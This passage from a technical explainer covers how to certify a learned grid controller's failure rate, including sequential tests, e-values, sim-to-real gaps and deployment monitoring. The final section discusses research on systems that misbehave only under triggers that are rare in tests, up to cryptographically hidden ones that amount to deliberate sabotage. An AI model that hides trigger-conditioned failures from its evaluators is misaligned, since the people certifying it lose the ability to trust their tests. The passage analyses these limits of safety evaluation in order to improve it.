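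A controller with p = 1% passes at the first chance 5.0% of the time. The second chance adds 2.6 percentage points to its probability of passing, the third 1.8, the fourth 1.4 and the fifth 1.1. By day 913, the total is 11.8%, more than twice the permitted error. If the utility kept testing indefinitely, the controller would be certain to pass eventually, because random fluctuations in the count would at some point bring the bound below 1%.

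GS and colleagues come close to recommending that testers add episodes until a controller passes. Their own certificates are unaffected because they all use a fixed 10,000 episodes. But in an appendix they list the smallest number of episodes that can certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence, from 45 with no failures to 2,275 with 100, and then suggest adding episodes adaptively while certification still looks feasible. A tester who worked down the list and stopped at the first pass would approve a controller with a true failure probability of p = 5% almost 20% of the time by the fourth row, at 132 episodes.

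Stopping early can also raise the false certification rate of Bayesian tests. Jiang and Yang's rule for landing controllers approves a controller as soon as the posterior probability that it meets a 5% limit reaches 95%. A controller exactly at that limit passes 7.8% of the time under this rule, compared with 3.7% if it is checked only once, after 100 landings. The posterior probability is still correct for someone who believes the prior, but it does not control this error rate.

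### A test that can stop at any time

The utility can check the results after every day if it uses a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking. Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s. The version here compares the hypothesis that p equals the limit ε with the hypothesis that p equals a lower value q, chosen in advance. After each day, the utility multiplies a running score by the ratio of the probabilities of that day's result under the two hypotheses.

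- The score starts at 1.
- A safe day multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − ε).
- An unsafe day multiplies it by q/ε.
- The controller passes as soon as the score reaches 1/δ.

With ε = 1% and q = 0.5%, a safe day multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and an unsafe day halves it. At δ = 5% the score must reach 20. With no unsafe days, it reaches 20 after 595 days, since ln 20/ln(0.995/0.99) = 594.7. Each unsafe day adds about 138 safe days to the requirement, the number needed to double the score.

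To see why this limits the error, think of the score as a gambler's money. If p is exactly ε, the average factor is

(1 − ε) · (1 − q)/(1 − ε) + ε · q/ε = (1 − q) + q = 1,

so the game is fair. If p is higher, unsafe days are more common and the game is unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 can't have more than 1 on average at the end. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the gambler checks. This is Ville's inequality. It means that the utility can stop, pause or extend the test whenever it likes.

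However, this test is stricter than the exact bound for any given record. The utility's record of 3 unsafe days in 1,000 gives a score of 19.0, just short of a pass, although it passes comfortably under the exact bound. With another 11 safe days, it would pass this test too.

The choice of q affects how long the test takes, but not its error rate. The averages below are approximate.

| q | Clean record passes after | Safe days added per unsafe day | Average length if p = 0.1% | Average length if p = 0.5% |
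|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | 450 | May never pass |
| 0.3% | 426 | 171 | 510 | 3,020 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 690 | 1,940 |

If p is 0.5%, a fixed-length test needs 2,546 days to have a 90% chance of passing the controller. The sequential test with q = 0.5% needs about 1,940 days on average and is certain to pass the controller eventually, though it may take much longer. With the same q, the score tends to shrink if p is above 0.72%, so the test can fail to pass acceptable controllers nearer the limit. A utility that is unsure which q to use can run several scores side by side and pass the controller when their average reaches 20, because the average of several fair games is still a fair game.

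### A bound that stays valid throughout

The same test can also produce an upper bound on p. For every candidate value of p, the utility keeps a score against that value, with q set to half that value, and rules the value out once the score reaches 20. The bound is the largest value not yet ruled out, and the utility can recompute it every day. With at least 95% probability, none of these daily bounds is ever below the true p. Statisticians call such a series a confidence sequence.

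After 1,000 days, 3 of them unsafe, this bound is 1.01%, compared with 0.77% for the exact bound. With no unsafe days, it is 0.60% instead of 0.30%. Although this bound is looser, the utility may publish it every morning and may even report its lowest value so far.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that an earlier safety guarantee used the same confidence level at several stages of one analysis without dividing the allowed error probability among them. The chance of an error at some stage could therefore exceed the stated figure. This mistake is easy to overlook because each stage is correct on its own. They recommend confidence sequences as a possible repair.

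### Certifying a controller while it runs

Statisticians now call a score like the gambler's money an e-value. Its defining property is that its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses e-values to adjust a safety filter while a robot is moving. The robot starts with a margin known to be safe and switches to a smaller one when the evidence is strong enough.

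Each step multiplies the score for a candidate margin by 1 + λ(ε − Z), where Z is 1 if the model's error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. This is the same as the likelihood-ratio score with q = ε − λε(1 − ε). In the paper's example, with ε = 10%, δ = 5% and λ = 0.5, the score grows by 5% after each step without an excess and falls by 45% after each excess. A margin passes after 62 steps in a row without an excess.

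The method tests many margins at once without dividing δ among them. An error that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so whenever a small margin passes, every larger one passes too. A false certificate for any margin therefore implies a false certificate for the largest insufficient margin, which happens with probability at most δ. The method does divide δ when it restarts the tests to collect newer evidence. Each restart gets a smaller share than the last, and the shares add up to δ even if the restarts never end.

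Trakas and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot in a maze, with a 30% limit on the chance of an excess at any step. The deployed margin stayed within that limit in every run, and the exact bound implies that it breaks the limit in at most 1.5% of runs. Two existing methods, which control only the long-run average, broke it at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. The robot finished in about 51 seconds with the least cautious version of the new method, compared with 54 when it always kept the largest margin.

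The robot's situation keeps changing, so a certificate shows only that a margin was adequate at some earlier moment. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues have to assume a known limit on how fast the risk can rise. They also bound the chance of leaving the safe region at any time during a run, but with a 30% limit per step and δ = 15%, that bound reaches 100% within six steps of the earliest moment at which the margin could change. A utility that wants to limit the probability of an unsafe day should keep its controller frozen and apply the sequential test to whole days.

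## From simulated scenarios to real operation

The certificate bounds p for simulated days, but the utility cares about real ones. To apply the bound to real days, the utility has to assume that storms are as common in the simulator as in reality, that the test days are independent, that the simulated physics is right, and that nothing changes once the controller takes over. In their paper on simulation rollouts, Vincent and colleagues assume an exact simulator and independent runs, and concede that neither assumption ever holds exactly.

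### The mix of scenarios

As the example of calm and stormy days showed, the mix of scenarios can determine whether a controller passes. If a controller fails on 0.2% of normal days and 3% of stressed ones, its p is 1.04% when 30% of days are stressed, a split similar to DEPLOY-RL's, and 0.34% when 5% are. Its p exceeds the utility's 1% limit when more than 28.6% of days are stressed.

A single total count cannot be corrected afterwards for a wrong mix, but separate counts can. Say the utility runs 1,000 days of each kind and finds 2 unsafe normal days and 30 unsafe stressed days. With an error level of 2.5% for each kind, the exact bounds are 0.72% and 4.26%. Both hold with at least 95% confidence, so for any share s of stressed days,

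p ≤ 0.72% × (1 − s) + 4.26% × s.

This stays below 1% as long as s is no more than 7.9%. The utility has doubled its runs, and the limit is stricter than the true 28.6%, but it no longer has to guess the weather in advance. It can certify the controller for any share of stressed days up to that limit and check each year's records against it. The correction works only for categories the utility separated, and the 4.26% no longer applies if the stressed days become more severe.

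### Runs that share the same weather

Now suppose the utility has only 100 independent weather days and simulates each one ten times with different demand and line faults. The resulting 1,000 runs are not independent. If a controller fails on 1% of weather days, whatever the demand and faults, a single such day in the sample produces ten unsafe runs, which exceeds the usual limit of 4. The controller therefore passes only if none of the 100 days is one on which it fails. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, compared with 2.9% if all the runs were independent.

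The exact repair is for the utility to count weather days as the trials and mark a day unsafe if any of its ten runs was unsafe. The probability that a day includes a failure is at least the probability p that a single run fails, so an upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on p. This repair requires many weather days. With 100 failure-free days the bound is 2.95%, no matter how many runs each day holds, and meeting a 1% limit takes 299 such days. If failures are scattered across runs rather than tied to the weather, a day of ten runs is also almost ten times as likely to include a failure as a single run, so good controllers will often be rejected. Using one run per weather day, picked beforehand, avoids this increase but discards the other nine runs.

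The betting score from the previous section can use all ten runs. Let Z be the fraction of a group's runs that were unsafe. The average of Z is p even if the ten runs are strongly related, so multiplying the score by 1 + λ(ε − Z) after each group still does not raise it on average for any controller at or above the limit. With the largest allowed bet, λ = 1/(1 − ε), a controller with no unsafe runs passes after 299 groups, as before. A single unsafe run delays the pass by only ten groups. But a group in which all ten runs fail permanently sets the score to zero, so a careful tester would bet less.

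### Independent scenarios with unequal risks

If the test set has a fixed mix of scenarios, such as exactly 900 calm days and 100 stormy ones, the number of failures is not binomial, but the exact bound is still valid when failures are rare. Unequal risks can also arise by accident. For example, in their work on robots trained from demonstrations, Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials while the light changes at sunset.

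The bound remains valid because of an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956. Let p̄ be the average failure probability of the n scenarios. If c is at most np̄ − 1, the chance of c or fewer failures is no higher than it would be if every scenario had failure probability p̄. Certification is false only when p̄ is above ε, so it is enough to check that c ≤ nε − 1. For the utility, nε − 1 is 9 and c is 4, so the limit of 4 unsafe days still keeps the chance of false certification at or below 2.9%, with p̄ in place of p.

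The reason is short. Pick two scenarios with risks p₁ and p₂, and let K′ be the number of failures among the others. If p₁ + p₂ is held fixed, P(K ≤ c) depends on the two risks only through the term

p₁p₂ [P(K′ = c) − P(K′ = c − 1)].

Replacing both risks with their average makes the product p₁p₂ larger. When p̄ is at least 1%, K′ averages at least 8, so its distribution is still rising at 4 and the bracket is positive. Averaging the risks therefore makes a lucky pass more likely, and the worst case is the binomial, where every scenario has the same risk. For example, a controller that fails on 0.2% of calm days and 8.2% of stormy ones has an average failure rate of 1% over 900 calm days and 100 stormy ones. It passes 2.5% of the time, slightly less than the binomial's 2.9%, because a fixed mix removes the chance of drawing too few storms. The earlier counterexample with two runs doesn't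 meet Hoeffding's condition, since np̄ − 1 was 0.95 and c was 1.

The result covers only the average risk over the test scenarios. When 100 of the 1,000 test days are stormy, that average is useful if a tenth of real days are stormy too. An average over the fading light of a single evening is of little use.

### A fixed library of scenarios

Many testers draw from a finite list instead of a random generator. Suppose the utility has a library of N = 5,000 recorded days and tests n = 1,000 of them, chosen at random without repeats. If M days in the library would end unsafe, the count follows the hypergeometric distribution:

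P(K = k) = C(M, k) C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

A 1% limit allows 50 unsafe days in the library, so the utility needs to rule out M = 51 or more. With M = 51, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer unsafe days is 4.1%, and the chance of seeing 6 or fewer is 9.1%. The critical count is therefore 5. This is one more than in the binomial test because the utility has already seen a fifth of the library and is uncertain only about the rest.

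The claim is also narrower, because it is only that at most 1% of these 5,000 recorded days would end unsafe, and it does not cover days outside the library. If the recorded days are independent draws from the weather the grid will face, the 1,000 tested days are too, and the ordinary limit of 4 supports a claim about new days. Running all 5,000 would show exactly how many days in the library end unsafe but would still leave uncertainty about next year.

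### How wrong the simulator can be

Even with a perfect mix of independent scenarios, the simulated grid may respond differently from the real one. Let A be the set of unsafe episodes. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. Since A is one such set,

p_real ≤ p_sim + TV.

The utility's bound on p_sim is 0.774% and its limit is 1%, so TV can be at most 0.226%. This means it must be possible to pair real days with simulated ones so that the two days are identical in all but about one pair in 440. If the controller acts every five minutes, a day has 288 steps, and small errors at each step can add up. To guarantee the daily total by summing these errors, we would need the simulator to be wrong on no more than about one step in 127,000.

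Engineers are unlikely to establish that. Total variation is also far too strict a measure for comparing a simulator with a physical system. If a deterministic simulator is off by one watt on every line's load, it never reproduces the real trajectory exactly, so its distance from reality is 100%, even though it may correctly classify every scenario as safe or unsafe.

Vincent and colleagues compare only the outcomes of simulated and real operation. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, adding α to the exact bound restores the guarantee. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose starting positions varied more or less than the tester had assumed, and the adjusted bound kept its confidence level whenever the gap was within α. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. For a pass or fail test, justifying an α of 0.2 percentage points requires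 knowing the real failure rate about as precisely as the certificate would establish it. But if the simulator understates the failure probability by 0.23 percentage points and the tester ignores the gap, the chance of certifying a controller with a real failure probability of 1% rises from 2.9% to 12%.

A ratio is often a better way to describe the error. If no unsafe episode is more than R times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

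p_real = ∫_A (f_real/f_sim) f_sim dx ≤ R × p_sim,

where f_real and f_sim are the two densities. The table shows how much error each version tolerates at a 1% limit.

| Simulated record | Exact bound | Largest TV, in percentage points | Largest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 unsafe in 1,000 | 0.77% | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| 0 unsafe in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 0 unsafe in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.97 | 33 |

More simulation cannot raise the tolerated TV above one percentage point, but it can keep raising the tolerated R. A utility that allows for an R of ten can compensate by requiring a much better record in simulation. However, R is infinite if real operation includes unsafe episodes that the simulator cannot produce. If these episodes, together with any others whose ratio of real to simulated probability exceeds a chosen finite R, have a total real probability of h, the bound becomes R × p_sim + h,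 and simulation gives no information about h.

A utility with long records can estimate R fairly well for inputs such as wind and demand, but usually not for the physics. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a different kind of gap, the error in the average next state for every state and control input. The bound requires data and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change between sampled points. A bound in physical units is more natural for engineers, who could respond by testing against tighter line limits. But a bound on the average next state does not limit how far the system can stray on a single bad day, so it would not support the certificate on its own.

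### Adding real trials

The alternative to bounding the simulator's error is to correct it with real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot on a small number of real tasks and repeat each one in simulation. They then estimate average real performance as

average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of many further simulations.

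The first term corrects the simulator's bias, so the confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor. One experiment used a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and had to handle other objects. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. By the study's estimate, achieving this without the extra simulations would have taken over 25% more real trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another experiment it was about −0.05, and simulation did not help at all. Adding simulations also stops helping at some point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends only on the pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes the same limit for its version of the method.

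An interval 16 percentage points wide is no use for a 1% limit, but the idea carries over to exact bounds. A real day can be unsafe only if its simulated twin is also unsafe or if the simulator missed the failure, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + P(real day unsafe, simulated twin safe).

Suppose very many simulations have shown that p_sim is 0.3%. The utility must then show that the probability of a missed failure is below 0.7%, which requires 427 pairs without a missed failure. A test using only real days would require just 299 days without a failure, but a controller with a real failure rate of 0.3% would often fail it. That controller would need a test of 1,049 real days to have a 90% chance of passing. If the simulator reproduces nearly all real failures and misses one on only 0.01% of days, the controller has a 96% chance of passing the paired test with 427 pairs. A good simulator can therefore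 save more than half of the real days. If the simulator is bad, the paired test becomes harder to pass but remains safe.

The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) does not need pairs. It keeps a betting score against each candidate value of the real average, and only real outcomes change the score. It uses a bank of simulators to set the size of each bet, giving more influence to those that predict the real outcomes well. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval but cannot invalidate the guarantee. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

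However, no such method can certify a 1% limit with fewer than 299 clean real days, whatever the simulators predicted, because a guarantee that holds for any simulator must also hold for a misleading one. Chen and Weng's formula for the bets also works poorly when failures are rare. With simulators that predict 0.3% and a limit of 1%, its full-strength version gives a bet more than twice the largest allowed. Even if the bet is capped at the maximum, a single unsafe day would erase most of the accumulated evidence.

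### A controller that changes its own conditions

The controller itself can also make real conditions differ from the test. Suppose the utility takes the test's starting states from years of human operation, when operators left the batteries half full at midnight. If the learned controller drains them every evening, each real day starts in a state that the test barely covered. The utility can reduce this problem by running the controller for several simulated days and testing only the last one.

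*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) measured such an effect on simulated transmission grids. Grid operators want to know whether losing any one line would overload another. Checking every outage with a full power-flow calculation is slow, so they score the outages with a fast approximation and skip the full calculation for those that look harmless. Manoharan required, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload.

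On a grid with 300 nodes, Manoharan replaced a simple dispatch rule with a controller that minimised cost and ignored outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. A cut-off calibrated under the old rule then skipped too many of these outages, and 16.6% of all the outages it skipped caused overloads. On a stressed grid with 1,354 nodes, the figure for an old cut-off was 67.1%. Kushwaha and Biron's safety margins, calibrated on recordings from a different controller, failed in the same way.

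The remedy is to discard the old calibration and check a fresh sample at every operating point:

1. Score all the outages with the fast approximation.
2. Choose some at random, without looking at the scores' accuracy, and run the full calculation on them.
3. Start with the strictest cut-off and compute the exact upper bound on the overload rate from the sampled outages below it. Loosen the cut-off step by step until the bound exceeds 15%.
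4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the last cut-off that passed, and skip the rest.

This method applies fixed-order testing to a finite library, the list of outages. The binomial bound is slightly conservative because the outages are sampled without replacement. Only the sample is random, so the guarantee holds for any operating point the controller produces, and a bad approximation increases the number of calculations without adding danger. On the 300-node grid, 4.3% of the skipped outages now caused overloads, but the method had to run 84% of the full calculations. On the larger grid, the figures were 1.1% and 47%. Manoharan also repeated the test over thousands of batches of outages. The method was allowed to exceed the 15% budget in up to 10% of batches, and it did so in 5.8% on one grid and in none on the other two.

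A 15% budget is loose, and at 1% the method saved work only on the largest grid. The method limits the rate of harmful outages among those skipped, but does not show that any particular skipped outage is harmless. Manoharan has tried it only with two conventional dispatch rules, not yet with a learned controller. It assumes the full power-flow calculation is correct, so it protects against changed conditions but not against errors in the simulator.

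### Monitoring the risk in operation

After deployment the utility can keep estimating the risk. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for systems whose mistakes take a lot of work to identify. It draws a random sample of recent cases, has someone label them, and computes an upper bound on the current error rate that stays valid under repeated checking. If the bound is below a threshold, the system keeps running; otherwise it hands over to a fallback, and may return to an older version or retrain. Warning signs, such as unusual inputs, influence how many cases are labeled but never replace the labels. The scheme had almost no safety violations in tests on image classification and synthetic data.

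A grid operator has the opposite problem. Every unsafe day is obvious, so labels take no effort to collect, but there are few days of data. After a month with no unsafe day, the exact upper bound on the current failure probability is 9.5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 clean days, and by then the season has changed. Real outcomes are more useful for detecting a problem. If p is 1%, the probability of two or more unsafe days in a given month is only 3.6%, so a month like that is good evidence that the certificate no longer applies. For early reassurance, the operator is better off feeding each month's weather and starting states into the simulator and repeating the exact test with fresh runs, although the result then depends again on whether the simulator is accurate.

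### Failures triggered by conditions that are rare in tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems that behave badly only under a condition, called the trigger, that is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but is sold to someone in a snowy region.

Let a be the trigger's probability in a test run and b its probability in real operation. Compare a controller that never fails with one that fails exactly when the trigger is present. With probability (1 − a)ⁿ, none of the n test runs contains the trigger and the two records are identical. Any estimate of the real risk is then the same for both, but their true risks are 0 and b. The estimate must be off by at least b/2 on average over the two. So for at least one of the controllers, the expected error is at least

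(b/2)(1 − a)ⁿ.

The direct argument gives a bound of b/2, which is twice as strong as the b/4 in Srivastava's theorem, where the bound also includes a factor for how harmful the trigger is. If the trigger occurs on 0.01% of simulated days and 5% of real ones, a tester with 1,000 simulated days has an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points, more than double the utility's limit.

This does not contradict the binomial certificate, which applies only to the distribution the scenarios were drawn from. It is an extreme case of the scenario-mix problem, with R = 500. If the trigger were as rare in reality as in simulation, the second controller would fail on 0.01% of days and its certificate would hold.

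Srivastava's theorem on testers who choose their scenarios adaptively is less alarming than it sounds. It concerns triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, which no search strategy can find faster than random sampling. On average, such triggers are as rare in operation as in tests. For a trigger with a probability of 0.01% and 1,000 queries, the theorem guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points. To construct a trigger that no efficient tester can find but that is always present in operation, Srivastava needs cryptography and an environment that holds a secret key, which amounts to deliberate sabotage. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

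Srivastava recommends inspecting the model's internals as one way past these limits, but the theorem for this approach also assumes that the inspector has samples from real operation, which the black-box tester lacks. Most of the benefit comes from those samples. Even if the inspector reads the trigger perfectly, the theorem requires about 990,000 samples to estimate the real risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. A black-box tester with the same access could run the controller on the samples and count failures, and by Hoeffding's inequality would need about 18,000 for the same guarantee.

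For a controller trained in a simulator, the troubling case is a = 0. A neural network might respond badly to something absent from every simulated day, such as the noise of a real sensor or a delay in a real switch. More simulated days would not reveal this problem, just as they would not reveal the combination of faults that the simulator's designers never thought of. The trigger can appear only in real trials or in simulations that replay real sensor recordings.
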